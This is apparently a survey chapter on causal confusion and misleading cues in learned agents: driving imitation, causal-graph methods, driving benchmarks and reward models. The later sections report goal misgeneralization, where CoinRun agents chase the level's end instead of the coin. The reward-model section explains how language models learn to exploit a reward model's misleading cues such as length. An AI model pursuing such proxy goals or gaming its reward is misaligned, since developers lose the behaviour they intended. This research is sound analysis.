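A key never affects health, so KeyChest needs only one causal graph. One graph is not enough for a door that opens when pushed only if it is unlocked. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce an agent that learns a separate graph for each hidden condition, or "meta state". Its model assigns situations to codes and derives a graph from each code, as FCDL does, but the agent also chooses interventions to improve those graphs.

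The agent earns a curiosity reward for reaching situations where the model is unsure which arrows exist:

$$R = \sum_{i,j} H\left(\hat{M}_{ij}\right)$$

$\hat{M}_{ij}$ is the estimated probability of an arrow from variable $i$ to variable $j$ under the current code, and $H$ is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An arrow with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69, while one with probability 0.95 contributes only 0.20. The agent then sets variable $i$ to a new value and computes

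$$\Delta_{ij} = \log P(X_j^{t+1} \mid X^t, do(X_i = x_i')) - \log P(X_j^{t+1} \mid X^t)$$

A positive difference raises the probability of the arrow and a negative one lowers it. There is no margin around zero, so if $i$ has no effect on $j$, estimation noise may determine whether the probability rises or falls.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the hidden conditions are identifiable up to their labels. The proof assumes that a single graph learned from mixed data contains every arrow active in any condition. This is doubtful for rare conditions, since a test like CDL's can miss arrows that are seldom active. The model also infers the condition from the observed state, so it can't detect a lock if that state contains no sign of it.

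The tests reuse Chemical and Magnetic, with eight runs each. The new agent beat FCDL in every shifted test that Zhao and colleagues ran, but their returns for FCDL are lower than those Hwang and colleagues had published:

| Shifted test | FCDL, from Hwang and colleagues | FCDL, from Zhao and colleagues | Curiosity-driven agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-fork, two corrupted nodes | 15.27 | 13.98 | 14.65 |
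| Full-fork, four | 14.73 | 13.36 | 14.06 |
| Full-fork, six | 13.62 | 12.91 | 13.28 |
| Full-chain, two | 13.36 | 11.16 | 13.82 |
| Full-chain, six | 12.00 | 10.62 | 12.45 |
| Magnetic | 4.81 | 2.77 | 3.19 |

The new agent's returns are slightly lower than the published figures in full-fork, slightly higher in full-chain and much lower in Magnetic. The tests appear to be the same, since the returns for CDL and the true global graph match exactly. Most of the differences are smaller than the spread between runs, so it's hard to conclude that the interventions improved returns.

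The ablation results are also mixed. Removing intervention verification lowered prediction accuracy from 63% to 48% in full-fork with two corrupted nodes, but made almost no difference in full-chain.

### Local causal models as explanations

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) uses causal graphs to explain a trained agent. The method replays the agent's episodes and records expert-chosen features, such as the number of units of each type in the strategy game MicroRTS. For each pair of features, a statistical model estimates how raising one would change the other with the remaining features held fixed. The method adds an arrow to the graph if at least 95% of the estimates, after trimming both tails equally, lie on the same side of zero.

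The global graph summarises all the episodes, while a local causal model applies the same estimates to a single moment and gives each arrow a strength. In one MicroRTS position, the local model showed that either of two unit types would reduce the opponent's heavy units, and that producing more of one type meant producing fewer of the other. A player could use this to ask what would happen if the agent built something else.

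To check the local models, Zhang and colleagues used them to predict the agents' actions in four environments. The models were between 86% and 91% accurate. A decision tree did better in the simplest environment (94% against 91%) and worse in the other three. The test included only cases where the local model had found at least one cause of the action.

Zhang and colleagues also asked eight experienced players to predict what would happen next in MicroRTS. With the local models, all eight answers were correct, compared with four of eight when the players had feature-importance scores and could look back at earlier states. They treat this as exploratory evidence because the sample was small.

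An explanation can predict a policy's behaviour without identifying the cue the policy relies on. Zhang and colleagues say that their graphs describe the policy's behaviour over the collected episodes and do not recover its internal reasoning. In the Frozen T-Maze, for example, swapping the signal can show whether a settled agent follows the row or the signal, which replays can't show.

CausalXRL estimates effects from recordings, assuming that the chosen features include every relevant common cause. Zhang and colleagues therefore add elapsed time as a feature, because two counts that both rise late in the game could otherwise look causally related.

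### The number of tests

ReCCoVER's tests take little computation in a small environment. In the taxi environment, running five policies for three steps from each of about 141 altered states takes roughly 2,100 steps. Training the subset policies takes much more. With 30 features there are more than a billion subsets, so nearly all of them would get no training episodes.

Leaving out one feature at a time would need only 30 policies, but it can miss duplicated cues. If an agent can see the lead car's brake lights and measure its speed, a policy without one cue can still copy the car by using the other. Changing one feature at a time can also miss errors that appear only when two features take unusual values together.

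CausalXRL examines ordered pairs of features, so 30 features give 870 pairs. In tests, it built its graphs in half a second or less, while a method based on independence tests took up to 23 seconds. Zhang and colleagues still expect difficulty with hundreds of variables. Pairwise estimates also don't replace ReCCoVER's comparison between policies.

### Impossible states

Setting one feature and leaving the rest alone can produce an impossible state, such as two cars in the same cell of the traffic grid. ReCCoVER's novelty filter makes this more likely, because a state that has never occurred gets the highest novelty score. If a subset policy happens to do well in an impossible state, the result is a false alarm, since the agent will never face that state.

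KeyChest avoids this problem because the agent has to reach every test state through its own actions. But this means the agent can't test states it can't bring about, just as a car can't make a pedestrian step into the road. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that no sequence of interventions can reach some states, and leave the consequences for their method to future work. They also note that interventions use resources, which would be limited for a practical agent.

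### When experiments are unsafe

Some interventions are too dangerous to try on real roads, such as running a red light to find out whether the light matters. A simulator avoids the danger, but its results are only as good as its model of the traffic. Another option is to make better use of recordings. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) train an agent on a fixed dataset but change how often it sees each example.

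One method trains several copies of the network that estimates returns, and samples transitions more often when the copies give different estimates for an action. A variant samples the transitions with the largest prediction errors. Neither method requires knowing which cue is misleading.

One test builds on a traffic grid from Lyle and colleagues' project. A tile lights up when the car in front stops, like a brake light, and following it gives the right action in 98% of the data. Adding the tile quadrupled the training steps the agent needed to reach a good policy with random sampling, but hardly slowed learning with active sampling.

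The agent with ordinary sampling eventually reached the same result, which supports the idea that rare examples begin to matter once a network has learned the common ones. In the racing game Enduro, where the misleading cue was the agent's previous action drawn on the screen, active sampling also raised the best score by about 40%. But Gupta and colleagues tried this cue in 20 Atari games and chose Enduro because it was one of only a few that showed the problem consistently.

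Active sampling could repeatedly draw the ten frames in the driving log that show a pedestrian and a green light, but it can't supply combinations the log doesn't contain.

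## Misleading cues in imitation learning, reward models and learned goals

In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert, without a reward. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from what the expert could observe at that moment. The network can lower its training error by using any cue that predicts the action, even one that did not influence the expert's choice.

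### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive. The first has learned to brake when the indicator is on, although braking causes the indicator to light up.

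Such a rule can do well in training. Suppose 1,000 frames contain ten stops, the driver brakes for 20 frames at each, and the indicator in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the indicator is on" is then wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it. That makes 20 errors, so the rule is right 98% of the time. Once the network is driving, however, the indicator shows whether the network itself was braking one frame earlier. If the indicator is off, the network doesn't brake, so the indicator stays off and the car never stops.

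The brake indicator is a local proxy only if the image also shows the reason for braking. The indicator being on is never a reason to brake, but it tracks the right action in the middle of a stop and misleads at the start of one. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard as a hidden common cause of the braking and the indicator. If a parked van now hides a pedestrian whom the driver saw a second ago, the indicator carries information that the rest of the image lacks. It then belongs with brightness and traffic density, and masking the dashboard removes useful information.

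To test for the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the imitators' input in two control tasks and three Atari games. These imitators either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as imitators without the previous action, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves in held-out recordings better but scored lower when they played.

The same pattern appears in another group's driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Networks that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving in held-out recordings better than networks that did not. But they drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot, so the exact ratio is unreliable. Ordinary overfitting is unlikely to explain the worse driving, because it would also have worsened the predictions.

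### One list of causes for every state

De Haan and colleagues look for the true causes by marking each state variable with a one if it influences the expert's action and a zero if it does not. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ such lists. A single network learns a policy for every list $G$:

$$\pi_G(X) = f(X \odot G,\ G)$$

The product $X \odot G$ sets every variable marked zero to zero. The network also receives $G$ itself, so it can tell a hidden variable from one whose value happens to be zero. (ReCCoVER's subset policies work in much the same way.)

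Many of these policies fit the recordings, so choosing between them requires new evidence. The imitator can run some of them and compare their returns, or ask the expert what to do in the states where the policies disagree most. Trying every list of variables would take too long, so the method assumes that each variable raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount, whatever else is on the list.

Comparing returns identified the correct list in both control tasks within tens of episodes. In Pong and UpNDown, it made the imitator perform as well as one that had never seen the previous action. Asking the expert helped in the control tasks but not in the Atari games.

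Statistical tests on the recordings alone would have failed. In the MountainCar control task, the true causes of the expert's action are the car's position and speed. Once we know the previous state and action, these share only 0.013 and 0.019 bits of information with the expert's next action, while the misleading cue shares 0.027. We would therefore conclude from a test that hardly anything influences the expert. The physics is deterministic, so the previous state and action already fix the present position and speed, and observing them adds almost nothing. This violates the faithfulness assumption.

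The method also uses one list for the entire task. This assumes that the same variables cause the expert's action in every state, although De Haan and colleagues never say so explicitly. Gajcin and Dusparic objected to this assumption with their example of arm pain.

The assumption is harmless for the dashboard indicator, which doesn't belong on the list in any state. But for the traffic light, it causes the same problem as a global causal graph. The correct list has to include the light, so the policy for that list could still drive on when a pedestrian steps out while the light is green.

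An expert's gaze can point to different causes of their actions in different states. A driver may look at the traffic light when the road is clear and at a pedestrian when there is one. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani et al., 2025) recorded where people looked while playing Atari games or driving in CARLA, a driving simulator, and trained networks to respond most strongly to the same parts of the image.

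Drawing the previous action on the screen lowered the scores of ordinary cloning in all 15 Atari games, with drops ranging from 1% to 64%. Training with human gaze raised scores over cloning by an average of 27% in these altered games and 13% in the normal ones. In CARLA, where the network drove the car itself, the gain was 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. The CARLA comparison used only one trained network per method and did not isolate any one cue. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes look at irrelevant things, and that their method is not designed for misleading cues spread over time, such as the car's recent path.

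### Shortcuts in driving tests

A closed-loop test can reveal the problem with the dashboard indicator, because the model controls the car and its own actions determine its next input. The problem doesn't show up in recordings, where the expert's actions determine what each frame shows. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) presents a closed-loop test built in CARLA from 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a change that was absent from the models' training.

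Some of these changes should not affect the driving, such as a construction cone in the next lane or pedestrians standing safely on the pavement. Cones and pedestrians are reasons to brake or steer when they are in the car's path, but here they are outside it, so they are locally irrelevant causes. A model that has learned to change lanes whenever it detects a cone will change lanes unnecessarily when the cone is in the next lane.

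The other changes do require a reaction, such as going around an unfamiliar obstacle, braking for an animal instead of a pedestrian, or waiting at a completely blocked road. Across all the changes, the success rates of seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the matching familiar routes. These are the success rates of the four best models and of a rule-based driver that knows the true state of the simulator:

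| Model | Familiar routes | Changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| Rule-based driver | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The rule-based driver's results show that the changed routes were not much harder in themselves. PlanT 2.0 is the most informative case. It receives the true positions of objects rather than camera images, so poor vision can't explain why it lost nearly a third of its successes.

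But the 22.8% doesn't measure only reliance on misleading cues. The largest drop came in situations that call for unfamiliar behaviour, where the four best models lost 53.6% of a score that combines success with driving quality. A model may fail there because it has had no practice at the required behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road.

One scenario puts a wall across the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it. All four models' scores fell from near-perfect to zero. SimLingo adjusted its planned path to the printed road, so it was using the look of a road surface as a local proxy for free space. The picture can't explain all the failures, since PlanT 2.0 also failed and doesn't use camera images.

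An earlier study of that model, *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025), tested individual cues by editing the list of objects that the model receives and observing how its planned path changed. When a construction site was moved to the opposite lane, the model still swerved as if the site were in its own. When only the cones behind the site's warning sign were removed, the model planned to drive into the sign. It had learned to react to cones, wherever they were, rather than to obstacles in its way.

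PlanT 2.0 also used the car's rotation as a cue. In four scenes with an obstacle ahead and oncoming traffic, Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the car in small steps. At around 10 to 15 degrees, the model's predicted speed jumped to that of normal driving, although the oncoming lane was not clear. The training recordings contained only successful manoeuvres by a rule-based expert that waits until the road is clear before pulling out, so a turned car always had a clear road in training.

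Rotation here is a local proxy for a clear road, and the correlation is a form of policy confounding in which the expert's policy misleads the imitator. The tests measured the model's plans without executing them, so they show that the model uses this shortcut, but not how often it causes a crash.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of whether driving models respond to pedestrians, using camera images recorded on real streets. It compares six models' plans in 246 scenes before and after removing a nearby pedestrian from each. It also varies the car's speed, because the car was stationary in most of the recordings. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. With the pedestrian restored, the model moved its plan clearly out of the way in only 15 of these cases (1.9%).

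In a second edit, Yang and colleagues darkened the images to look like night. In at least 77% of scenes for every model, this changed the plans more than removing the pedestrian did. The researchers treat the darkening as a change that calls for no reaction. This is questionable because careful drivers slow down when it is harder to see, and a separate detector found the pedestrian in all the original images but only 90% of the dark ones.

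The low avoidance rate is worrying, but it does not show which cue, if any, misled the models. A model that ignores a pedestrian may be relying on the traffic light, on its own speed or on nothing in particular. The test was also open-loop, so a model that planned badly had no chance to correct itself afterwards. Some of the models take several past frames as input, and those frames may have shown a stationary car while the edited speed was 8 metres per second.

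Even a closed-loop benchmark can miss traffic-light errors if its score doesn't count them. *DriveZero* (2026) reports that a reward for obeying red lights cut a policy's red-light violation rate from 3.88% to 2.03%, while all six of its benchmark scores fell. Because the benchmark doesn't count these violations, a developer who compared only the scores would have picked the policy that ran more red lights.

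### Length and style in reward models

The same question arises for language models, whose reward usually comes from another network. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which is better, and train a reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. If the reward model uses a misleading cue, the language model learns to produce that cue.

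Length could be a cue of this kind. Suppose 80% of prompts ask for an explanation, and people prefer the longer of two answers for 80% of these prompts because it usually covers more. The other 20% ask for a single fact, and people prefer the longer answer for only 20% of those. The rule "longer is better" then matches people's preferences in 68% of all pairs ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$), but in only 20% of the single-fact pairs.

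Removing length from the score for every prompt would stop this error, but it would also discard a cue that is useful for most prompts. A reward model with no other information would then be right half the time. If it could distinguish the two kinds of prompt and reverse its length preference for the second kind, it would be right 80% of the time.

Length can be a proxy for answer quality or a cause of it, depending on the prompt. When a prompt asks for an explanation, length is a local proxy for coverage, since padding an answer adds words without making it more complete. But when a prompt sets a limit of one sentence, extra length itself makes the answer worse. The effect of formatting also depends on the prompt. A numbered list may make a recipe easier to follow but make a letter of condolence worse.

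A tester could separate these cases by padding answers without adding content, which should never raise their scores. If padding raises the scores of explanations, the reward model is using length as a proxy for quality. If it also raises the scores of answers that state a single fact, the model is applying that proxy to prompts where people prefer short answers. An average over all prompts would not distinguish the two cases.

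Experiments with robots suggest that more comparisons would not necessarily solve the problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study in which reward models learned from people's preferences in three robot tasks. The models relied on the wrong features even with many comparisons. Demonstrations designed to teach the robot reduced the amount of data needed, but every method of collecting preferences remained prone to the error. This is only indirect evidence about answer length, because the tasks were physical and the result concerns misleading features in general.

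### The coin at the end of the level

In the examples so far, it is natural to say that an agent or a reward model misjudged a situation. In other cases, an agent appears to have learned the wrong goal.

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

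In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game and then put the coin in random places. The agents still ran and jumped to the right-hand end but generally ignored the coin. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had required the same behaviour.

Counting how often an agent gets the coin can hide this, because an agent that runs through a level will often hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore also measured how often an agent would pass through an invisible coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline of this kind. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

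PPO, the algorithm used in these experiments, trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different things. The critic gave high values to images of the end of a level, and the presence of a visible coin made no noticeable difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the actor passed through the wall all 114 times it got there.

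### Adding the missing combinations

The most direct remedy is to break the correlation in training. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and more random levels helped further. That 2% is still twenty times the share of frames with a pedestrian on green in the invented driving log. The agent also loses its entire reward for a level if it misses the coin, so even rare levels can strongly affect what it learns.

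The new positions can be limited to part of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level also learned to find coins elsewhere. Presumably the agent sometimes reached the end without the coin or had to turn back for it, which was enough to distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end.

A maze task needed far more variation. The agent had to find a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within increasingly large regions around that corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always worked.

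Rarity alone does not easily explain this result. If the cheese is often outside the corner, the misleading situations are common and reduce the agent's reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents also favour goals that are simple to represent or that give more frequent feedback. A corner may be easier for the network to recognise than a small piece of cheese.

Added variety also has to be of the right kind. The CoinRun levels already differed in layout, obstacles and enemies, which taught the agents to get through new levels but not to look for the coin. In another maze, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. However much it trained with yellow lines, it could not have learned whether colour or shape defined the goal.

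### Misreading a situation or pursuing another goal

There is a good case for treating the agent's position in CoinRun as another misleading cue. Anywhere before the end wall, the best guess from position alone is to go right, but if the coin is behind the agent, the best action is to go left. This fits the definition of a locally spurious cue, and the right-hand end is a local proxy because reaching it never earned any reward by itself. The remedy is also to add the missing combinations, as it would be for pedestrians on green. The critic fits this description especially well because it predicts reward from the wrong part of the image.

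Langosco and colleagues recognise that goal misgeneralization resembles a model's reliance on unreliable features, but argue for a separate category because the agent remains competent. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which an agent gets stuck or acts at random. Incompetence causes accidents, but an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

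They make this distinction precise with two probabilities for the agent's path $\tau$. The first, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is the probability of the path if the agent is trying to maximise some reward, averaged over many possible rewards. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is its probability if an arbitrary policy produced it. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little of the intended reward but, on average,

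$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

In a small grid world, this test assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to a policy that got stuck when it started somewhere new. The calculation is impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun the judgement is based on watching what the agent does.

Another way to separate the two errors is to ask whether correct information would fix them. If a car fails to stop because it didn't detect a pedestrian, better detection will fix the problem. Better detection won't help an agent whose goal is the right-hand end of the level, because it will run past a coin even when it has detected the coin perfectly. On this view, "misleading cue" is the wrong description of CoinRun, because the agent may have located everything correctly.

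However, the same test classifies the car that relies only on the light as having the wrong goal, because its inputs include the pedestrian and it drives on anyway. We could describe the car as misjudging when to stop or as competently pursuing the goal of obeying traffic lights, and both descriptions predict the same collision. Describing behavior in terms of a goal is more useful in CoinRun because the goal accounts for a long series of different actions. The agent jumps gaps and dodges enemies in levels it has never seen, and we can predict all of this by assuming that it is trying to reach the end.

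The evidence that the agent learned one wrong goal is still weak. The actor and the critic treated the end wall differently, so the agent had no single target. The rule "move right unless something is in the way" would also produce most of the observed behaviour without representing a goal. Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals could explain their agents' behaviour, and claim only that at least one plausible proxy explains it.

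According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires a proxy that correlates with the intended reward in training and diverges from it later. Every case therefore involves a misleading cue in the broad sense, but an agent can also rely on a misleading cue without having learned the wrong goal. PlanT 2.0, for example, relied on one when it planned to pull out into oncoming traffic, and nothing suggests that it was pursuing a different goal.

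The cue behind a wrong goal is not always a local proxy. In another of their mazes, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half the keys were useless.

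A key is a real cause of reward while there is still a chest for it to open, and a locally irrelevant cause after that. A CoinRun agent that could still see the coin would lose no reward if the coin's usual location were hidden, but an agent that couldn't see keys would struggle to open any chests. The key-collecting agent has to learn when another key stops being useful, just as the driving agent has to learn when a green light stops being a reason to go.
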